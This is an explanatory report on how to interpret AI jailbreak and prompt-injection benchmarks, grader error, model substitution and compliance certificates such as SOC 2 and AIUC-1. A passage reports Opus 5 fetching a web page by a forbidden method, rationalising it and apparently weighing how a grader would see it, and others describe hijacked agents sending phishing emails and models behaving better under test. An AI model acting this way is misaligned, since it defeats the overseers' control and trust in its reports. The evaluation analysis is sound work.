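An early Cisco test did much to establish DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards. In January 2025, Cisco's researchers tried 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, on DeepSeek R1, which blocked none of them. In the same comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%, though many headlines treated the weakness as peculiar to the Chinese model. The test showed that R1 offered almost no resistance to these attacks, but it did not show that American models in general were much better.

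CAISI, the US government's testing institute, published a broader evaluation in September 2025. When it used a common jailbreaking technique on R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and used malicious instructions to try to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or handed over login details.

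Wording alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, and CAISI tested both jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents, which most private rankings don't. The weakness is that CAISI's American models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two providers whose models later withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test. Including Grok or Gemini might have made the American average considerably worse. CAISI's 94% also describes the model itself, and a company that offers DeepSeek's model in its own product can reduce the risk by adding filters.

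In rankings of newer models by private firms, neither Chinese nor American models consistently score higher. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but the model from the American company Nvidia did worse. On F5's index, Qwen 3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 92.31, 0.01 points above the American model Claude Fable 5.1.

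## How much does a test result prove?

FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly chosen attacks on Claude Fable 5, and none of them was a universal jailbreak. This suggests that universal jailbreaks are rare among attacks of the kind FAR.AI drew from, but it doesn't prove that none exist. If more attacks were tried and none succeeded, that would be evidence that they are even rarer.

### When no attack succeeds

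Suppose that a share p of all the possible attacks would work. A randomly chosen attack then fails with probability 1 − p, and n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of failures is very unlikely. Statisticians usually look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no success at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three" that FAR.AI used in its cost estimates. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%.

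FAR.AI's 67 techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so even if at most 0.3% of them are universal jailbreaks, there could be more than 300,000. This limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. It doesn't cover a technique outside the 67, or an attacker who adjusts each message to the model's last reply.

The 500 attacks that FAR.AI's red-teamer put together don't support any such limit. The rule of three would give 0.6%, but it assumes a random sample, and the red-teamer used experience to pick combinations likely to work, so it is unclear what the 0.6% would be a percentage of. The attacks' failure against Claude is probably stronger evidence than the failure of 500 random attacks would be, since the same 500 did so well against Grok and Gemini, but nobody can express that extra strength as a percentage.

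Timm and colleagues found that across the five domains for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The red-teamer was mostly exploiting weak points that random search had also found. Random search may therefore be a decent guide to where an expert using the same techniques would succeed, although this evidence comes from two models with weak safeguards.

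Headlines about perfect scores often omit the number of attempts. Fortune (2025) reported that Holistic AI, a London risk and compliance firm, had called Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance "flawless" after the model withstood every jailbreak the firm tried. If a firm tries 50 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be almost 6%.

Running more attacks doesn't help much if the attacks are weak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, but he warned that the failures provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

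Anthropic has reported no successful attacks in a more demanding test, which covered 129 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 was using a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers attacked 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training data, VentureBeat reported. Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the web. If they were, the upper limit would be 3/129, or about 2.3% of sites.

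The zero also seems to depend on Anthropic's extra safeguards. The system card for Opus 5, which describes Anthropic's own tests of the model, reports a 3.70% success rate without those safeguards, apparently on the same browser test. The zero is therefore not a reliable guide for a business that runs the model without them.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

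1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This matters even for the best scores on Gray Swan's tracker, such as Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% within 15 attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which uses a similar Gray Swan benchmark and describes the result as the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The 2.3% is therefore best read as the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.023 would give a success rate of about 0.16% per attempt, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 79% of the time.

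In practice, success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark after one, ten and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares these results, and the figures Schneier quotes, with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

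| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Attack attempts are not independent, mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Almost any attack may work in one scenario and none in another, so early successes come from the easy scenarios and later attempts go into the hard ones. Many attacks are also nearly identical, so when one fails, the others like it tend to fail too.

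If attacks succeed in 2.3% of Gemini's scenarios within 15 attempts, the success rate after 1,000 attempts depends on how much the scenarios vary in difficulty. It would still be 2.3% if attacks can never succeed in the other scenarios, and 79% if all the scenarios are equally hard. The true rate should lie between these two figures, provided the attacker's thousandth attempt is no better than the first. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed 79%.

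An attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets can ignore this problem. Suppose he sends one malicious email to each of 100,000 people whose assistants run on a model with a one-attempt rate of 0.2%. If his emails are as good as the attacks in the test, he can expect about 200 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

Sending a plain request many times can work about as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, 50 times each. They used no jailbreak, only a setting that makes the model's replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt without a jailbreak, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, which also had about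 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but most of the 17 jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model.

### Errors by the grader

All these rates also depend on the grader, which can make two kinds of error. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the real success rate is p, the tester will on average observe:

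observed rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If 1% of attacks on a model succeed, and the grader correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, the observed success rate would be about 2.9% (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02). Over 10,000 attacks, the grader would flag about 288, of which 90 would be real successes and 198 mistakes.

The same grader makes a weak model look better than it is, recording an actual failure rate of 50% as 46%. It also hides differences between strong models. If one model fails ten times as often as another, at 1% compared with 0.1%, their observed rates would be 2.9% and 2.1%.

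In principle, a tester can correct for these errors by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This correction works badly for strong models because the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. With an observed rate of 2.9%, a false-positive rate of 1% would give a real rate of about 2.1%, and one of 3% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. If people check 500 failed attacks by hand and find that the grader wrongly marked ten as successes, the false-positive rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Having people read every reply that the grader flagged takes less work, and is feasible when there are only a few hundred. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the successes the grader missed.

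Missed successes are the bigger problem in FAR.AI's test. The grader's miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyber to 33% for biology. An attack that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This may partly explain why the test found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It can't be the whole explanation, since some attacks on Grok 4.3 qualified as universal biology jailbreaks under the same rules. The 33% is also uncertain because it rests on only about 60 successful replies. But the biology results deserve less confidence than the cyber results, and a reader would not guess this from the leaderboard.

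Human labels aren't a perfect standard for checking the grader either. FAR.AI had two people separately label a fifth of the sample. Their agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of replies from each. The observed success rate is still 60% for one model and 46% for the other if the grader recognizes 90% of the first model's successes and mistakes 30% of its failures for successes, but recognizes only 76% of the second model's successes and mistakes 16% of its failures.

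They also cite real cases. One research team found that its graders often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. Other researchers have found that graders tend to favour text from their own model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack method. FAR.AI reported them by model where it could.

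### Comparing scores from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same kind of thing and each measures it accurately. They work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI systems, but their argument doesn't depend on any particular product.

Their clearest example of the first problem is a study of jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model. It reported that a method of varying the model's settings succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a rival method. But the researchers sampled 392 replies to each request for the first method and picked the one that looked most harmful, while they sampled only one reply for the rival. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by the two-year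 survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

The requests can undermine the second condition. Ten requests in the reused collection of 160 were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly have broken the rules in one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study's reported success rates of above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore less alarming than they sound.

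MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to make jailbreak scores more comparable. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft benchmark that tests each model twice with the same grader, first with plain harmful requests and then with the requests wrapped in known jailbreaks. The main result is the "Resilience Gap":

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies without attacks − share of safe replies under attack

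MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models got a lower safety grade under attack and that the average share of safe replies fell by 19.81 percentage points.

Subtracting one rate from the other removes part of the grader's error. If the grader has the same error rates in both rounds, its false positives cancel out, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. With the rates of 90% and 2% used earlier, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 17.6 points. But the error rates may differ between rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some jailbreaks confuse a model into producing nonsense, which graders can mistake for success.

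A small gap also doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model whose share of safe replies falls from 40% to 35% under attack has a gap of five points, while one that falls from 99% to 89% has a gap of ten points but is much safer both with and without attacks. Readers therefore need both the gap and the grades, which MLCommons publishes together.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge the draft's limits. It covers only open-weight models and doesn't name them, so nobody can use it to choose a provider. The attacks are public, and the underlying safety benchmark covers only single-turn conversations in English. Goel and colleagues describe that benchmark's results as indicators, "not guarantees". The draft takes its requests from a practice set that developers can use while building their models, whereas MLCommons keeps a separate set hidden for official safety grades. A developer could therefore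 have trained a model on the requests in the jailbreak test. MLCommons planned better graders, more languages and public rankings for the full version.

Current tests can rank the same model very differently. FAR.AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak, the same result as for Anthropic's models. On the index that F5 Labs published a week later, GPT-5.5 came seventh with 78.47 points, behind models from Nvidia and Alibaba. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, attackers hijacked it within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

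These results don't contradict one another. FAR.AI tested whether a user could get detailed help with weapons and cyberattacks, Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could take over the model, and F5 mixed both kinds of attack. GPT-5.5 may be well protected against the first kind and less so against the second, a difference that an average of the three scores would hide.

Even one firm's rankings can disagree. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini came first on F5's test of multi-step attacks and seventh on its general index. Claude Fable 5 led the general index but wasn't in the top ten for multi-step attacks. F5 doesn't make clear whether the model did badly on that test or wasn't tested.

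Providers' own results are no easier to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 20.0% within 15 attempts. The tests used different attacks and scenarios, and OpenAI averaged over attempts while Gray Swan counted success within 15, so a reader can't tell whether the results conflict.

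### Is the tested model the one people use?

A careful test is of limited use to a customer who gets a different model from the one tested. This happens more often than one might expect, because companies can run the same model in different ways. Many cloud companies offer open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and a company can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which slightly changes the model's replies.

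*Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a way for outsiders to detect such changes with black-box access. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the online service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the difference between the two sets of replies with the difference chance alone would produce if both came from the same model. In tests of Llama models, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) gave replies that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only one or two such results.

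If the test finds a difference, someone else's jailbreak results for "Llama" may not apply to that service. The service isn't necessarily less safe, because the test can't identify the cause, and the host may have added a filter that makes the model more resistant to misuse.

The test needs a trustworthy reference. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, but they can compare a reseller's service with the official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. On two question sets, the test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

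An outsider can use the same method to look for silent updates by saving a model's replies and comparing them with new ones a month later. Without such a check, it is hard to tell whether a changed score reflects a change in the model or in the test. F5's index for the summer of 2026 illustrates the problem:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
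| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

A change in F5's attacks or scoring is a much more likely explanation for the June drop in scores than three providers weakening and then restoring their safeguards at the same time. All three models, which come from unrelated companies, fell in June and had largely recovered by August. Qwen3.5-397B is also an open-weight model, so its published weights don't change from month to month. F5 instead described the June results as a steep decline for the Qwen family and said that OpenAI's smaller models had lost much of their standing.

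Some scores may be out of date. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 94.57 points on F5's multi-step test in every monthly list from November 2025 to June 2026. Fresh tests would be very unlikely to give the same score eight times, so F5 was probably repeating an old result. A buyer who saw only the June list could not have known that the test might be seven months old.

Providers can also alter a model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, without changing its weights. F5 found that Grok 4.20 scored 89.61, whereas Grok 3 had scored as low as 17.94. F5 said it couldn't tell whether the improvement was permanent or came from new instructions that xAI might later change.

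A test result also depends on the model's settings, and the same setting can have opposite effects on different models. In Cisco's test, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast. According to SiliconANGLE, Cisco's researchers had found no public benchmark or provider document that mentioned this difference. However, Anthropic reports in the system card for Opus 5 that extended reasoning raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% without safeguards. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings because it expected this to make them harder to jailbreak, so its results may not apply to the same models at lower settings.

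Finally, most testers, including FAR.AI, use the API, while most people use an app. Anthropic says its alignment tests of Opus 5 focused largely on the model itself, not on products such as the Claude app. Some of Anthropic's safeguards redirect suspicious requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures, but believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. A tester who examined only Opus 5 would miss both effects.

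### Models that recognise tests and attackers who adapt

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. If so, its test results will be better than its behaviour in ordinary use. Testers have mostly checked for this by searching the model's reasoning for remarks that it might be in a test.

Opus 5 seems to be an improvement by this measure. Anthropic reports that it voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, but says the reason is unclear. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found cases where the model was apparently thinking about a grader without mentioning it.

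In one case outside training, Opus 5 fetched a web page by a method its instructions had forbidden. Its written reasoning argued that the rule didn't apply. The internal readouts suggested that it was considering how a grader would see its actions and had some awareness of being deceptive. These readouts are interpretations and could be wrong. Even so, a drop in how often a model voices suspicion of being tested is weak evidence that it can't recognise a test, and a tester with only black-box access can't examine its internals.

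It is harder to say how much this distorts jailbreak rankings. A model that refuses a request for weapon instructions because it suspects a test would probably also refuse a criminal who used the same words, since it cannot reliably tell a test from a real request. The risk of distortion seems greater in long tasks, where an artificial email account or an oddly empty website could reveal that the task is a test.

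Providers can also learn to block a fixed set of attacks. FAR.AI expected providers to have patched the exact wording of the jailbreaks it found online, so it rewrote them. Even so, fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against well-defended models, but adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI did not use, can do better.

The results for Opus 4.8 are consistent with this. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic attacked the model in a coding environment with an adaptive tool, also from Gray Swan, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole fourteenfold gap between 0.5% and 7.03%.

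Competitions provide evidence from human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one hosted by Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as the British and American government institutes. According to NIST, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer.

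An earlier Gray Swan competition also ended with every agent compromised. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, reports about 60,000 violations of the agents' rules in more than two million attempts, or roughly 3%. Depending on the model, 15% to 50% of the attacks that worked on one agent also worked on another. An attacker can therefore practise on another provider's model, where the target company can't see the attempts, and then use only the attacks that worked there on the real target.

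## What do certificates, attestation reports and company scorecards vouch for?

Attacking a model can't show whether the provider deletes chats on time or controls which employees can read them. Business customers who ask about this usually receive an attestation report or a certificate, based on an outside firm's inspection of some of the provider's records and procedures. Non-profits and universities also publish scorecards that grade providers largely on what they disclose.

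### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) created SOC 2 after customers began to treat SAS 70, a report on financial controls, as proof of security. Zeltser explains in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that under SAS 70 a company could choose which controls the auditor looked at. SOC 2 added predefined criteria and a written assertion by management that makes the company formally accountable for the report's claims.

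An examination goes roughly like this:

1. Management describes the system: its services, software, staff, procedures and promises to customers. It also decides where the system ends, so a provider can include its developer interface and leave out its consumer app.
2. Management chooses from five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.
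3. Management lists the controls that it believes meet the criteria. A control is a routine safeguard, such as a quarterly review of which employees can open the chat database.
4. The auditor tests the controls by interviewing staff, watching procedures and inspecting a sample of records, such as two of the year's four access reviews.
5. The auditor lists the exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described. Management can add an explanation.
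6. The auditor gives an opinion. A clean opinion means that the description is fair and that the controls give reasonable assurance, though not certainty, that the company meets its commitments. A qualified opinion means the same apart from a stated problem.

A report with several exceptions can still end in a clean opinion if the auditor thinks they were minor or that other controls made up for them. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

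In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A provider that wrote its deletion procedure last week could get a clean Type I report on it, but would have to follow the procedure for months to get a clean Type II report.

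Ordinary users rarely see either type. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, explains on *We Get Privacy*, a podcast from the law firm Jackson Lewis, that businesses typically use SOC reports in their dealings with each other. Companies usually share them only with customers who ask, and the public version, SOC 3, leaves out the individual tests and their results.

### "We delete chats after 30 days"

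A Type II report may not cover a provider's promise to delete chats after 30 days. If the provider chose only the security category, the auditor would examine who can open the database and how the provider wipes discarded disks, but would have no particular reason to check whether it deletes chats on schedule.

A SOC 2 report covers the promise if the provider adds the confidentiality or privacy category. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) explains that privacy concerns personal data and confidentiality concerns sensitive information more generally. A contract that a company pastes into a chatbot would normally fall under confidentiality, and a patient's question about her diagnosis under privacy. Many suppliers leave privacy out. The software company Precisely (2026) announced in July that it had added privacy to its existing report, and described the category as covering personal information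 from collection to disposal.

If the provider does include it, the auditor would probably read the deletion procedure, check the settings of the program that erases old chats, and inspect its logs for a sample of nights. They would also want to know who can change the program, because somebody could switch it off between checks. They might then pick 25 chats that should have been deleted and look for them in the database.

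If all 25 chats are gone, the same reasoning that applies to failed jailbreaks gives (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so the true share of chats that survive could still be about 11%. That estimate is too pessimistic for an automatic program that does the same thing every night, so correct settings are better evidence than 25 missing chats. But the program also repeats any mistake, so if it never touches a certain log file or backup, sampling the main database won't reveal the copies left there, however many chats the auditor picks.

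A clean opinion would therefore leave several questions unanswered. Copies may survive outside the boundary that management drew, for instance with a contractor whose controls the report excludes. The provider may have trained a model on the chats before erasing them. Providers also usually reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it, so an auditor could probably have found that OpenAI's controls were working as described in 2025, while a court order forced it to keep most consumers' deleted chats. And the opinion covers a period that may have ended months before the customer reads it.

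Even so, a Type II report that covers data deletion is much better evidence than a privacy policy or a phone's network traffic, because an outside auditor has examined the storage.

### No criteria for AI

In August 2026, SOC 2 still had no criteria specific to AI. Auditors could fit AI risks into the general criteria, but each firm had to decide how. The accounting firm Baker Tilly, for example, suggests that companies monitor models for errors, drift and corrupted training data under the optional processing integrity category. Another auditor could examine a similar provider's servers and staff accounts without testing anything about the model. Both providers would have a clean SOC 2 report, and a buyer would notice the difference only by comparing the lists of tests.

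The AICPA has since proposed a revision of the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that it adds "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, although auditors may adopt them earlier.

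The revision would narrow the gap but not close it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point of focus, as long as they meet the criterion. Unless the AICPA changes this, a provider could do little about prompt manipulation and still get a clean opinion if its auditor accepted that the broader criterion was met.

O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is also proposing to revise the rules for management's description of the system. This proposal may help readers more than the first, because a clearer description would make it easier to see whether the model is inside the system's boundary.

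### ISO certificates and who stands behind them

To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company has to assess its information security risks, assign responsibility for them, choose controls, and regularly review whether they work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) describes the standard as covering the risks, ethics, transparency and oversight of AI systems. The certificate covers how a company manages these risks, so a provider could in principle identify jailbreaks as a risk, accept more of that risk than a customer would like, document the decision properly, and keep its certificate.

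ISO writes the standards but leaves certification to separate certification bodies. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check that these certifiers are competent. Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO 42001 (Schellman, 2026). An unaccredited firm can still sell a certificate with "ISO" on it, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

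US states license the accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits, and accountants from other firms periodically review their work. The company being audited still picks its own auditor, as with ISO certification.

### Templates and the Delve allegations

Software has made SOC 2 reports much cheaper to obtain. Tools such as Vanta and Drata collect evidence automatically and supply standard controls, which works well for routine matters like laptop encryption. But standard controls may not cover an AI provider's less common risks, such as chats ending up in training data. Zeltser also says that auditors who work quickly and keep their clients happy win repeat business.

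The profession has issued similar warnings. In February 2026 the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility". The AICPA later issued guidance for the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work, which the magazine covered in *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. According to CertPro, a compliance firm, the AICPA wants auditors to fit their tests to each company instead of using one template, and planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from June 1.

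Between the magazine's warning and the expanded oversight, an anonymous author alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold fast compliance, fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and sent customers to firms that approved the reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats the claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

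Delve disputed the allegations. According to the newsletter 1 Smart Business Story, it attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could plausibly explain the similarities, because SOC 2 reports share a lot of wording and a typing error in a template will appear in every copy. But they don't address the more serious charge that the auditors' conclusions came from Delve. If that is true, there was no independent examination.

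Some customers moved to rivals. According to WeMoral, the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and a class action followed. Neither event shows whether the reports were false. AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, and that it will act if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, skipped peer review or had no licence.

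The case matters even to companies that never used Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that businesses that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. They would also have struggled to spot the problem, since a fabricated report can look just like a real one. The best defence is probably to check the audit firm's licence and peer review record, and to ask the supplier for details that a template wouldn't contain.

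### AIUC-1: a certificate that includes attacks

AIUC-1 is meant to fill the gap that SOC 2 and ISO 42001 leave in covering how a system behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

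According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited firms, the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and other adversarial tests, then decides whether to issue the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year. Quarterly testing is an advantage because providers often change their models.

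The number of tests varies a lot. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs' voice agents, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's own staff. The difference may be justified, since the two agents do different jobs and face different people. But readers can't tell from a count of tests how many attacks succeeded, or how many failures AIUC would tolerate. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" and doesn't eliminate risk.

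A certificate also covers only the agent that the company submitted. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit. A certificate for a customer-service agent built on Claude would be weak evidence about a different agent built on the same model with other tools.

Zeltser's main worry is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. With ISO 42001, by contrast, separate organisations write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose fees came from the companies they rated. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's early investors, so at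 least one person with a stake in a major provider also has a stake in the certifier.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a good argument to the extent that AIUC carries the losses. In the ElevenLabs case, AIUC said its tests had enabled "leading insurers" to offer the policy. If those insurers bear most of the loss, they have to be the ones who insist on strict testing, and they will need several years of claims to learn whether certified agents cause less damage. Insurance also encourages attention to harms that lead to claims. An agent that gives a customer wrong information may quickly cause a claim, but employees could quietly read private chats without one ever being filed.

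In October, Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported that the AICPA and AIUC had created a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The scheme is being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The combination makes sense because an auditor can check the deletion program while AIUC tests the agent with attacks. A buyer should still check that both examinations cover the same product.

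### Grading companies on what they disclose

A certificate shows that a company passed, so it does little to help a buyer choose between two companies that both passed. Scorecards compare companies, but mostly on evidence the companies themselves publish.

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and benchmark results up to June 3, and sent the companies a survey on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Seven experts then graded each area, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale,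 where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also directly helps a company's score, because it gives the experts more to credit and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has little to do with how well it protects users' chats.

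The letter grades exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, while a C+ starts at 2.3, so the institute evidently rounds down. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline could be very small. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score of 2.01, 0.27 points lower than OpenAI's.

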